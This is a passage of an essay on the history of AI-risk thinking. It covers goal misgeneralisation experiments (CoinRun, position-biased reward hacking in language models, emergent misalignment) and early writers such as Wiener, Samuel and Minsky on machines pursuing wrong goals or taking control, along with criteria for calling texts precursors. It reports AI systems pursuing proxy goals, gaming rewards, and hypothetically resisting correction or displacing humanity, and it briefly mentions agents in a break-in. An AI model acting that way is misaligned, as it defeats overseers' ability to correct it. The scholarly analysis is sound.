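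Allen's more serious complaint was that Yudkowsky jumped to a superhuman machine without explaining how it would be developed. Allen thought the risks might depend on the route, so that superintelligence developed from self-driving cars might carry different risks from superintelligence developed from military robots. Yudkowsky's argument does have this gap. The tank network only sorts pictures, the superhuman machine controls a galaxy, and in 2006 he had no example in between.

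### Keeping a skill under a wrong aim

Later researchers supplied some examples and a distinction that helps to judge the dispute. When conditions change after training, a system may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue an aim its makers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The tank network became incompetent at finding tanks, as Hibbard said, whereas the smiley-face machine would stay competent, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

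Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues introduced the idea for systems that learn from reward in "Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning", which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and collect a coin. As *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the researchers then placed it at random. The trained agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. The reward was correct, but during training, going to the end had earned it as reliably as seeking the coin.

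Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a game with keys and chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although they needed only half. This is arguably better evidence of an aim than CoinRun, because an agent needs a different route for each arrangement of keys, whereas "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" is close to a fixed rule. The team's formal account of goal misgeneralisation draws on co-author Laurent Orseau's method of asking whether a goal or a mechanical rule explains behaviour better.

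The CoinRun agents had learned from reward, the approach Hibbard defended, and they combined skillful action with a wrong aim. The experiment therefore counts against his claim that such a combination is contradictory. But the agents were simple game players, and nobody had trained them to agree with people about categories. The experiment does not show whether a much more intelligent system would learn the human consensus, as Hibbard expected. It also does not show whether an agent with a wrong aim would resist correction, because the game gave the agents no opportunity to resist.

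### How the change of conditions works

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the change of conditions mathematically. It starts with a true goal, such as getting the coin, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level. Some levels distinguish the two, because an agent that does well by the proxy can do badly by the true goal. A constant, C, sets how large the difference has to be. If α is the share of such levels in training and β is their share in later use, the change is one in which

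0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1

The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because almost no cases in training then distinguish the goals, while almost all the cases the learner encounters afterwards do.

The same quantities can describe the tank story, with photographs in place of levels. In the researchers' 200 photographs, α was 0 because every tank came with clouds. If half of the Pentagon's photographs showed tanks, and the weather was unrelated to which ones did, a network that judged by the weather would be wrong about half of them. β would then be 0.5, and the network would do as well as chance. If instead every tank stood in sunshine and every empty forest under cloud, the network would be wrong every time, and β would be 1.

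The same network would have looked incompetent in the first case and like a reliable weather detector in the second. Test results therefore depend partly on the examples the testers choose, and a low score alone cannot show whether a system has lost a skill or is using it for something else.

### What researchers have found in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language models from several families on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every example was true and logically sound, but the models learned to favour the position of the answer over its content. Their behaviour also shifted on material unlike the training questions. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

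The paper describes this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, but it may be closer to the tank network. If the correct answers were spread evenly over four options, a model that always chose A would score 25 per cent, the same as guessing. A system can also follow the rule "choose A" without planning anything. The experiment is good evidence that language models can learn the wrong rule from correct examples, but weaker evidence that they acquire a goal by doing so.

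*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave in many others. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with examples of harmful advice, and even with unpopular opinions about aesthetics. In both effects, what the model learns spreads beyond the training examples in ways the trainers did not intend. But a model trained to give harmful advice was taught something bad and applied it too widely, while in the tank story and in CoinRun the trainers rewarded only what they wanted. Correcting the examples is therefore a more obvious remedy for harmful advice than for photographs with accurate labels.

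None of these results shows a language model keeping a wrong goal while people try to stop it. Nobody can confidently attribute the Hugging Face break-in to goal misgeneralisation either, because METR did not trace the agents' behaviour to their training.

### What a shared cause shows

The tank network, the CoinRun agents and Yudkowsky's imagined machine all go wrong because conditions change after training. Writers on unreliable automation already understood the general problem. When Parnas argued that nobody could test missile-defence software under realistic conditions, he too meant that engineers can learn little from a successful test about situations it leaves out. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this limit of testing, because his machine has to seem safe while people can still correct it. He also classed both the tank network and the smiley-face machine as technical failures, because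 their makers misunderstood what their code would do.

The two failures share a cause, but they are different kinds of danger, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the other. A network that misjudges a photograph does no harm until somebody acts on its wrong answer, whereas a machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces acts on its own mistake. That machine also passes the resistance and capability tests. The tank network fails both, because it cannot work around anyone who tries to stop it and a larger version would only misread the weather again.

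Gwern explains the difference by separating biased data from wrong rewards. When a system keeps learning in use, its mistakes from biased data become new examples that help correct it. A wrong reward is worse, because a better learner pursues it more effectively. The distinction is useful, but CoinRun shows that biased data can also produce the more dangerous kind of failure. The reward was right and only the placing of the coins was misleading, yet the result was a skilled agent with a wrong aim.

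More varied training examples should help with both. Photographs of tanks in sunshine would have made the weather a poor guide, and coins in different places would have made always running to the end a bad strategy. But trainers have to think of the missing cases in advance or find them while they can still change the system. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that nobody would have taught the young AI to reject molecular smiley faces, because it could not yet make any. By the time it could, people's frowns would count for little against the vast number of smiley faces it was making.

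## Early texts that fit both descriptions

Yudkowsky made his point with two examples, the tank network and the smiley-face superintelligence. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made much of the same point with one, a program that learns to win games. Wiener also worried about machines that were merely fast, and about people who trusted them too much. Later writers combined these worries, so their texts are hard to classify. A text can qualify for the strict count only if it discusses goal-directed machines, but a discussion of machines that simply fail can qualify it for the joint count.

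### A program that learns to win

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), disputes the belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener replied that machines could exceed some of their designers' limitations, which might make them both effective and dangerous.

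His main evidence came from programs that played draughts, or checkers, the best known of them by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener explained how they worked in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. The program gives every legal move a figure of merit, which in a simple case is

merit = a × command + b × mobility + c × pieces

Command is roughly how much of the board a player controls, mobility is freedom to move, and a, b and c are weights. Wiener mentions 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights. Suppose one move gains two points of command and nothing else, while a second gains one point of command, two of mobility and one piece. With weights of 10:3:2, the moves score 20 and 18, so the program chooses the first. With 9:4:4, they score 18 and 21, so it chooses the second.

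A program with fixed weights can be beaten by the same trick every time. A learning program reviews its past games and changes the weights to favour the positions that mostly led to wins, so nobody has to choose them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs clearly played better than the people who had written them. He concluded that the programs were no longer completely under their makers' control.

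Wiener's evidence shows that Samuel could no longer predict his draughts program's moves, but not that he had lost control of it. Samuel could have switched it off whenever he liked. Wiener himself later noted that Samuel was no expert at draughts and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice.

Wiener's more serious case was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to learn from. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to decide how to score them. Suppose the rules award ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deduct one for each of the country's own cities lost. A policy that destroys 30 bases and loses all 100 cities scores 200, while keeping the peace scores zero. Wiener warned that such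 a machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

In the book, he doubted that anyone could write better rules. No one had lived through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so people could only guess at the damage, and whoever gave the lowest estimate could pose as a patriot. Rules based on those low estimates would favor war too readily, and so would a machine that learned from them.

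By the success test, Wiener's machine pursues a wrong goal, because it does what the scoring rewards. The computer in Leveson's chemical reactor also followed its instructions, but it applied a written rule. Wiener's machine would search for whatever policy scored best, and improving that search could make the war worse. The passage therefore belongs in the strict count, as long as the machine would find its own policy and its commanders could not judge that policy in time.

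### Too fast to correct

Wiener thought the commanders might well be too late. People can criticise a machine only once they understand what it is doing, and a fast machine may have finished by then, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver reacts. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working switch but lack the information he needs to know that he should use it.

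The argument that machines can act too fast for people to correct them applies to both wrong goals and malfunctions. Wiener's example is a bottle factory with a program that maximises production, whose owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The fault there is a wrong goal, but the same delay would also hide a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve, so speed does not by itself place a text in either category. Bainbridge's operator, who cannot check a computer's decisions in real time, has the same difficulty with a machine that has no goal.

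Wiener's machine is so fast that it can finish before anyone intervenes, so he hardly needed Yudkowsky and Omohundro's idea that a machine might resist correction. He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If the strict count requires resistance, it excludes this sentence, even though the sentence is probably the clearest early statement of the problem of wrong goals.

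Wiener comes close to describing machines that resist human control only in his passage on slavery. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener argued that nobody can be completely both. He imagined that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. He thought that increasingly capable machines were bringing the world closer to the takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. However, a Greek slave had wants of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such wants. The passage fits the strict count only if intelligence brings independent aims with it, which Wiener assumed without argument.

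*God and Golem, Inc* also deals with plain unreliability. Engineers hoped that "failsafe" devices would reduce the danger of nuclear war by making machines fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. Wiener thought this was useful against dangers already recognised, but of little use against unfamiliar ones, such as a remote danger that could exterminate the human race.

He was similarly wary of the programs that the United States and Russia wanted for translating each other's texts. One check was to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, then see whether it was still recognisably the same. Passing this test would be necessary but would not prove the translation good. If leaders based an important policy on a translation, even a small chance of error might have disproportionately large consequences. He wanted an expert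 linguist to stay in charge, and he expected that medical machines that diagnosed patients without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, which does local harm, a mistranslated threat between two nuclear powers could do global harm, although Wiener left readers to draw that conclusion. If he intended it, the book fits both descriptions, even for someone who rejects everything he wrote about learning machines.

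Wiener is therefore a stronger exception to the sparseness claim than his absence from the usual list of eight works suggests. *Science* is technical literature by ordinary standards, and he published there five years before Good's chapter on the ultraintelligent machine. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* finds a strong overlap with that site's discussions of AI risk and quotes the war game as an example. But Wiener's article in *Science* is four pages long, not a major work, and his short book covers these arguments alongside machines that copy themselves, artificial hands and the Book of Job.

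### What Samuel refuted

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, reusing Wiener's title and adding "A Refutation". *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces his central passage. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "or they are subsidiary intentions derived from these".

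This is a fair answer to the passage on slavery. If a machine's intentions all come from its programmer, there is no reason to expect an independent desire to dominate him. Wiener had once held much the same view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will".

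Samuel denied that a machine was a genie, but the machine he described follows its instructions literally, so his reply doesn't answer Wiener's war game example. A machine that wins the game on points but loses the country in doing so is carrying out its instructions exactly, and its programmer wrote the wrong ones. The genies and talismans in Wiener's stories are dangerous for the same reason. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener took the moral to be that magic is "singularly literal-minded", and expected automation to be like that too. He had made the point as early as 1949, in an essay that *The New York Times* asked for but did not print. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that he wrote there that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought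 to have asked.

Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" is a bigger problem for his argument. A program told to win at chess may come to fight for the centre of the board, though nobody mentioned the centre. The resistance of Omohundro's chess robot would also be a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it derives from an instruction its programmer gave. Samuel meant to reassure readers that a machine has no purposes of its own, but his description allows it to acquire dangerous ones from harmless instructions.

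Samuel made an exception for malfunctioning but treated faults as rare and therefore unimportant, which is reasonable for a program that plays draughts. In a nuclear warning system, a rare fault can be the main danger, as the failed chip of 1980 showed. Samuel objected almost entirely to the idea that machines have purposes, and he conceded that they can malfunction, which is the point on which Borning and Parnas later built their case.

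Samuel also made an exception for neural networks. He accepted that a large network trained by reward and punishment would behave unpredictably and might be dangerous, because nobody would know the connections inside it. He dismissed the danger for the time being because the largest networks were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, but added that practical machines of this type would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had been able to give them. The most capable AI systems now use neural networks, so by his own account Samuel's refutation does not cover the machines that people worry about today.

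Samuel's later verdicts were firmer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In his comments of 1981, he called Wiener's late concern with automation an almost paranoid obsession and said Wiener's fears were largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. He added that computers had become far faster, cheaper and more complex than Wiener could have foreseen in 1952. But twenty years of useful computers is weak evidence about putting a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone had tried.

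Samuel's reply bears on Yudkowsky's claim, in the draft of his chapter, that there was virtually no *discussion* of the risk, because a denial in a leading journal is part of a discussion. The reply contains no warning, so it might belong in neither count if they include only warnings. It would belong in the strict count if that count also included arguments about such machines.

### Minsky's careless design

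People often did not distinguish the fear of machines that obey too literally from the fear of machines that turn on their makers. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* feature, opens with both the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because his enchanted broom keeps fetching water as he ordered, and Frankenstein's monster, which acts on a grievance of its own.

Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, explained how unreliable automation might lead to catastrophe in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names*. He began with a warning close to Wiener's, and his examples included the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. He argued that it is dangerous to give a servant a wish without understanding how the servant will fulfil it. The more freedom people give the servant to choose the means, the more they risk accidents, and they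 may find out too late that it has misunderstood their goals or twisted them on purpose. Minsky also warned that people may not know their own goals. He thought it a mistake to imagine that everyone has a clear set of wishes and merely has trouble putting them into words.

In his afterword to Vernor Vinge's "True Names", Marvin Minsky wrote that the greatest risk would come when lazy people built programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful by learning. A small, careless design error could then be enough to make the machines put their goals ahead of ours. One of his examples was Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

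Minsky imagined an ordinary design error, of the kind Leveson studied, producing a machine stronger than its makers that pursues the wrong goal. The strict count includes his text if it goes by content, but not if it requires technical literature, because he wrote a few pages at the back of a novella, supported them largely with other stories, and didn't explain how such a program would work. Bostrom and Omohundro later treated the danger more systematically, but Minsky had described the main steps by 1984.

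### Programs that nobody understands

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener suspected that some people liked machines because a machine could take the blame. He thought the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience this way. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the surrender of responsibility to machines one of the main subjects of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions, and had been disturbed when they confided in it.

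In a chapter on incomprehensible programs, Weizenbaum described how many programmers add to a large system over the years and then leave, until nobody knows all the rules by which it reaches its results. By then people depend on the system, and nobody dares to make a major change because it might stop the system from working, so it can only get larger. Wiener had warned that people might understand their machines too late, but Weizenbaum thought they would never understand many programs at all.

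One of Weizenbaum's examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Officials had the Pentagon's computers turn true reports of the raids into false ones, and leaders with access to the secret output believed it because it came from a computer. The computers did what those officials wanted, so the harm came from misplaced trust rather than from a malfunction or a machine's goal. This makes Weizenbaum's work hard to classify.

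He would qualify for the joint count if one of his incomprehensible programs could cause a global catastrophe by going wrong. This is plausible, since he wrote about military computing, but it was not his main argument. He would qualify for the strict count only if the accumulated rules amounted to an aim that the program pursued, and he claimed nothing like that. He held that people should not give computers certain tasks, however reliably computers could do them, because the tasks call for human judgement.

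Donald Michie thought that incomprehensible machines were a technical problem that engineers could solve. He had worked on wartime codebreaking with Turing and Good, and later founded AI research in Edinburgh. His favourite evidence was the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, in which the side with the queen can nearly always force a win. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work backwards from finished games and store the best move for every position in a table. In 1977, two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen against this table and could not beat its defence, which looked bizarre to them.

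Michie (1985) describes a chess program whose aims neither the program nor its author could explain. Whenever someone asked what the program was trying to do, the answer was "It's in the table." The table was complete, but it contained none of the goals, threats and themes that a master uses to think about a position. It did not even indicate when to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

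Michie wanted programs to represent their knowledge in concepts people could share, and he wrote about this in *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980). He described a "human window" between two extremes that people cannot follow: a program that stores every answer in an enormous table and calculates almost nothing, and one that stores very little and examines millions of possibilities. A person can follow only a program that has a moderate amount of knowledge and reasons in a moderate number of steps.

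Michie and Danny Kopec, a chess master and computer scientist, applied this to more serious work in a 1983 report for the European Commission's forecasting programme, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts: Dangers and Remedies*. Someone who loses at chess can play again, but an operator in a nuclear power station, an air-traffic control room or a military command post may have to decide within minutes whether to believe a machine whose reasoning he cannot follow. He can cause a disaster by trusting it when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right. Making the machine more accurate does not remove the danger of wrongly overruling it, and may increase that danger if the better program reasons in stranger ways.

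The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) attributed disasters such as Three Mile Island to operators' incorrect mental picture of the system, and called it vital for military operators to keep their picture up to date in a crisis. The council wanted to correct the operator's picture of the machine, while Michie, who had seen two experts fail against a program that made no mistakes, wanted to redesign the machine.

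Michie and Kopec belong in the joint count if the mismatch could cause a nuclear war, and they give a reasonable basis for thinking it could, since they include defence among the dangers. Unlike most writers on accidents, they also meet the requirement that the machines be AI programs. The strict count requires that a machine's unreadable reasoning serve an aim its operators don't share, which neither man suggested. Their remedy would still help if a machine had such an aim, because operators who can read its reasons are more likely to notice the aim.

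### Breakdown and replacement

In *The End of the World* (1996), a survey of the possible causes of human extinction, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie grouped threats largely by source rather than by mechanism. Under computers he listed nuclear war started by a computer, the breakdown of a network that people had come to depend on for survival, and the replacement of humanity by intelligent machines. The network breakdown is a clear case of unreliable automation. For the replacement of humanity, he could draw on Moravec's work.

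Leslie's treatment of computers clearly belongs in the joint count, because he in effect made a joint count himself. Only the replacement of people by machines could put him in the strict count, and only if the machines took over by outmatching people who wanted to stop them. People might instead hand over to the machines willingly. Leslie worried that these successors might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be left to enjoy whatever they achieved. That would be a catastrophe even if the machines were completely obedient.

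An academic publisher issued the book ten years before Yudkowsky wrote that there were no major works to cite. The book is a major work on extinction, but only a few of its pages are about computers, so it contradicts him only if those pages are counted separately. Its author, who had no part in the later dispute, found it natural to discuss failing computers and superior ones together.

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine provides air, food, music and conversation. They have come to worship it, and no one understands it as a whole. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, begins to fail. The music develops odd noises, the beds stop appearing, and the air turns foul. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. When the Machine stops, everyone who depends on it dies. A few people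 survive on the surface, so by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition this is a global catastrophe but not extinction.

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine isn't trying to do anything to the people who live in it. When a young man escapes to the surface, long white tubes belonging to the Mending Apparatus drag him back underground, but they come because he has left a gap in a tunnel, and the apparatus closes gaps. To belong in the strict count, the Machine would have to aim to keep people inside and find another way to hold them if the tubes failed, and Forster gives no sign that it would.

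Forster's "The Machine Stops" is harder to include in the joint count. The Machine runs without step-by-step human control and destroys a civilisation by failing, so it meets the definition of unreliable automation. If that were enough, a story about a world that dies when its only aqueduct collapses would also count, although nobody would call an aqueduct artificial intelligence. The joint count therefore needs a stricter test than automation and a large enough disaster. The machine must do something that would otherwise need human judgement, such as deciding whether missiles are on their way, and must cause harm by doing it badly. Michie's control rooms and Wiener's translating machines pass this test. Forster's Machine passes only if keeping a world alive takes judgement.

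## Criteria for calling a text a precursor

Forster's story, like almost everything else written before 2006, meets some requirements for a place in the record and fails others. People who call an early text a precursor may mean that its author stated a later idea, anticipated part of it, or influenced the people who developed it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Turing stated in 1951 that machines would take control, but that does not show that anyone got the idea from him. A compiler could use at least six criteria to decide what belongs in the record, and each produces a different list.

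### Six criteria

One possible criterion is that the text names artificial intelligence or thinking machines. Rodd's "Safe AI: is this possible?" meets it by title alone, while Bainbridge's paper fails because she wrote about automation and never mentioned AI. This criterion is quick to check, but it depends on vocabulary. A compiler who searched titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss Wiener's article in *Science*, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". The compiler could instead ask whether Wiener's machines can think, but would then have to define thinking, which reopens the dispute over the meaning of AI.

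If the harm must be global, Borning's writing on nuclear war qualifies as a precursor, but Leveson and Turner's writing on six hospital patients does not. This requirement is not sufficient, since a paper on asteroids would also meet it. It is also unclear whether the author must mention the scale of the harm, which Wiener did not do in his warning about mistranslation.

A stricter criterion would require the harm to come about in the way later writers describe. Minsky's afterword meets it, because he imagined a careless error producing machines with goals of their own and the power to put those goals first. Parnas does not, because he feared that software would fail to do its job. The result depends on how generally the mechanism is described. Requiring the machine to resist correction excludes even Wiener's war machine, while requiring only an outcome that people did not foresee excludes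 hardly anyone. The sociologist Robert Merton opened a 1936 paper, which Muller quotes in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, by remarking that virtually every contributor to social thought had touched on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. The result also depends on which later writers are used for comparison. Borning describes the right mechanism if the comparison is with Maas and colleagues, who write about military AI and nuclear escalation.

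One criterion is whether the author meant to warn. This criterion can exclude someone who predicted what others feared. Schaefer meets it because she compares a warning error to a failed pacemaker. Moravec does not, because he expected machines to displace humanity but rather welcomed the prospect.

Unlike the previous criteria, influence depends on what happened after publication. Good's 1965 chapter meets this criterion because Yudkowsky took over its idea of an intelligence explosion. Turing's 1951 talk does not meet it, at least for the period when the talk was unpublished. A later text can discuss the same event as an earlier one without being influenced by it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) connects the failed chip with the present debate about AI, which a writer could do without having learned anything from Borning. A lack of citations is also weak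 evidence that a text had no influence. Merton used the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where a field absorbs an idea so completely that, as Muller explains, people use and teach it but no longer cite whoever first formulated it.

Finally, a compiler can require that the text be academic. The texts by Good, Wiener and Borning meet this criterion, while *Creating Friendly AI* and Minsky's afterword to a novella do not. *Mind Children* is a borderline case, since a university press published it but Moravec wrote it largely for general readers. The criterion makes sense for testing Yudkowsky's remark about the technical literature. It has little bearing on whether somebody had the idea, since good ideas can also appear in non-academic texts.

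### Meaning and later significance

Some historians distrust the search for precursors. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner complained that scholars credited writers with views on subjects to which the writers could not have meant to contribute, "on the strength of some chance similarity of terminology". One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer. Scholars had debated Marsilius's position on the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape long after his death.

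Skinner called a related mistake the mythology of prolepsis, in which a historian confuses the significance that a text or action later acquired with what it meant to the person responsible. His example was Petrarch's climb up Mont Ventoux in 1336, which historians have described as the dawn of the Renaissance. That description may explain why the climb interests people now, but Petrarch cannot have intended to begin the Renaissance. Skinner proposed that historians should never say someone meant or did something that the person could not have been brought to accept as a correct description.

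In a later chapter, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, Skinner drew on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin, who had argued that understanding a serious remark requires knowing both what its words mean and what the speaker was doing by making it. In a stock example from this branch of philosophy, a policeman warns a skater by telling her that the ice over there is very thin. Keane's *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, which is critical of Skinner, lists warning among the acts that a historian using this approach has to identify. So the criterion of intention, which looks like the most subjective of the six, is the closest to Skinner's own method.

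Calling Borning an AI-risk author requires showing that he could have accepted the label, and he probably could have, up to a point. The term "artificial intelligence" was about thirty years old when he wrote, he objected to DARPA's plans to use AI in battle, and he clearly meant to warn. But he was mainly arguing about launch on warning and the missile shield, and most of his article would stand if nobody had ever worked on AI. Wiener could more easily have accepted that he had warned about learning machines with the wrong purpose, because he said almost that himself, but he could not have accepted that he was contributing to AI alignment research, which did not exist as a field in 1960.

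### Checking that it is the same road

The French philosopher and historian of science Georges Canguilhem, in writings collected as *A Vital Rationalist*, was harsher than Skinner. He thought that an eagerness to find and celebrate precursors showed a lack of critical ability. A precursor is supposed to have travelled part of a road that someone else later finished. Canguilhem argued that before joining the two journeys, a historian should make sure that they were on the same road. He thought historians often skipped this step and moved a thinker from one set of problems and concepts to another.

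Canguilhem's study of the reflex shows how much checking he had in mind. Historians had credited the concept to Descartes, who explained some involuntary movements mechanically. Canguilhem pointed out that in Descartes's account, a sensation pulls on a fibre in the nerve like a cord, and a fluid then flows outwards to the muscle. The incoming and outgoing movements are of different kinds, so nothing is reflected. Canguilhem instead credited Thomas Willis, an English physician, who compared the movement along the nerves to light and described it as coming in and being sent back.

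A similar check separates Borning from the writers on goal-directed machines. Borning asked whether people could rely on a system that nobody could fully test, while Omohundro asked what a capable machine would do to protect its goal. Borning was pursuing a different line of inquiry, though arguably the one that Maas and colleagues later took up.

Wiener is harder to classify. He and Omohundro both began with a machine that acts on a purpose somebody gave it, but Omohundro reasoned from the economic theory of rational choice, while Wiener reasoned from draughts programs, slow human reactions and stories about wishes. Canguilhem would probably have asked whether "purpose" meant the same thing to both men before accepting Wiener as Omohundro's precursor.

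### Degrees of resemblance

Merton wanted people who compared old ideas with new ones to be exact about how alike they were. In "On the History and Systematics of Sociological Theory" (1967), he distinguished rediscovery, anticipation and adumbration. A rediscovery has essentially the same content as the earlier idea. In an anticipation, the earlier idea overlaps with the later one, but the earlier author did not draw the same implications. In an adumbration, the earlier author foreshadowed the later idea only dimly and drew almost none of its implications. Merton used "adumbrationism" for the habit of searching out faint resemblances and presenting them as near-identities.

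On this scale, Wiener's war game anticipates Yudkowsky's argument, because it includes a machine that has the wrong goal but not one that resists repair. Turing's few lines about machines taking control only adumbrate the argument, or vaguely foreshadow it. This ranking fits poorly with the usual list of eight early works, which includes Turing and leaves out Wiener. Borning does not foreshadow Yudkowsky's argument at all, but he did state much of the later idea that AI in nuclear command might help cause an accidental war.

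Merton also pointed out that people tend to notice the earlier version of an idea only after somebody has published the later one. They may then read the later idea into the old text. A useful test is therefore whether anyone saw the point at the time. Wiener does well on this test, because Samuel's reply shows that at least one expert reader in 1960 took the article to be about machines with dangerous purposes. Borning's contemporaries also understood that he was warning about computers and nuclear war, since others were making the same argument, but it is less clear that any of them thought of it as an argument about AI.

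### Why the present cannot be kept out

The historians' objections help prevent careless labels, but nobody could avoid later concepts entirely. A person looking for early writing on AI catastrophe needs some idea of what an AI catastrophe is, and the definition of a global catastrophic risk used here dates from 2008. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, Skinner concedes that one can never study what a classic writer said without bringing some of one's own expectations to it. He rejects a stronger assumption in EspacesTemps' interview *Quentin Skinner*, that certain concepts recur throughout history with one unchanging meaning.

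Other scholars think even this goes too far. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* criticises Skinner for denying that past political theorists contributed to perennial debates. How to control a powerful servant is plausibly such a debate, and Wiener traced it back through folk tales to Roman slavery.

The habit of looking for precursors is also hard to break. Even *Georges Canguilhem and Historical Epistemology* (2024), which is about what Canguilhem called the virus of the precursor, describes him at the start of its abstract as one of the main precursors of a movement.

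A sensible compromise is to let present interests decide which texts to look at, but not how to interpret what their authors were doing. A compiler may list Borning under AI risk because people now worry about AI in nuclear command, but it would be a mistake to describe him as someone who worried early about machines with wrong goals. Skinner's objection also applies to the strict count, which, like the joint count, selects old texts by an idea that became prominent later. The strict count is therefore no more faithful to the past.

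### A rule about motive

Compilers with hundreds or thousands of titles to sort cannot investigate each author's intentions at this length, so they write rules. Riedel and Deibel published the *TAI safety bibliographic database* in 2020, partly to help donors compare research organisations. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A text qualifies if it was directly motivated by the problem of making such AI go well and substantively addresses that problem, even if it never mentions transformative AI. It must be intended for researchers, which excludes popular books and articles, but it does not have to be peer-reviewed.

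Riedel and Deibel exclude a paper if it would probably have been written even without any concern about transformative AI. They therefore leave out most work on the safety of self-driving cars but usually include work on the foundations of decision theory for general AI.

Nearly everything written about unreliable automation would fail a test that required a text to be motivated by concern about transformative AI. Leveson and Turner were explaining patient deaths, and Borning was responding to the alarms of 1979 and 1980. They would have written the same papers if nobody had expected machines to become more capable than people. *Creating Friendly AI* would pass easily, even though it fails the academic criterion. Wiener might pass too, because he wrote his article about machines that outdo their makers, but someone would have to decide whether that was already a concern about transformative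 AI. The absence of any of these writers from the database would prove nothing, since Riedel and Deibel aimed at full coverage only for 2016 to 2020, and only for organisations with a declared interest in safety.

The rule caused trouble even for recent papers. A commenter who had co-written some of the borderline work pointed to two papers from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included the one with co-authors at DeepMind but not the other, which had four times as many citations. The commenter suspected that the compilers were judging motive by the organisation's name.

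Riedel replied that "motivated" referred to whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI, not to the author's private reasons. The commenter then raised the example of formal verification, whose limits Smith had described in 1985. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) had published a verification paper that attracted little interest, the commenter thought it would have been included, while more successful papers on the same subject by university researchers might not have been. Riedel answered that MIRI would probably have explained the connection to transformative AI in its paper, and that the consistent solution was to exclude the MIRI paper as well, because there were far too many merely relevant papers to include them all.

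Riedel's answer is reasonable for a list that two people maintain in their spare time, but it works poorly for texts written before 2006, because their authors could not have explained their connection to a field that did not yet exist.

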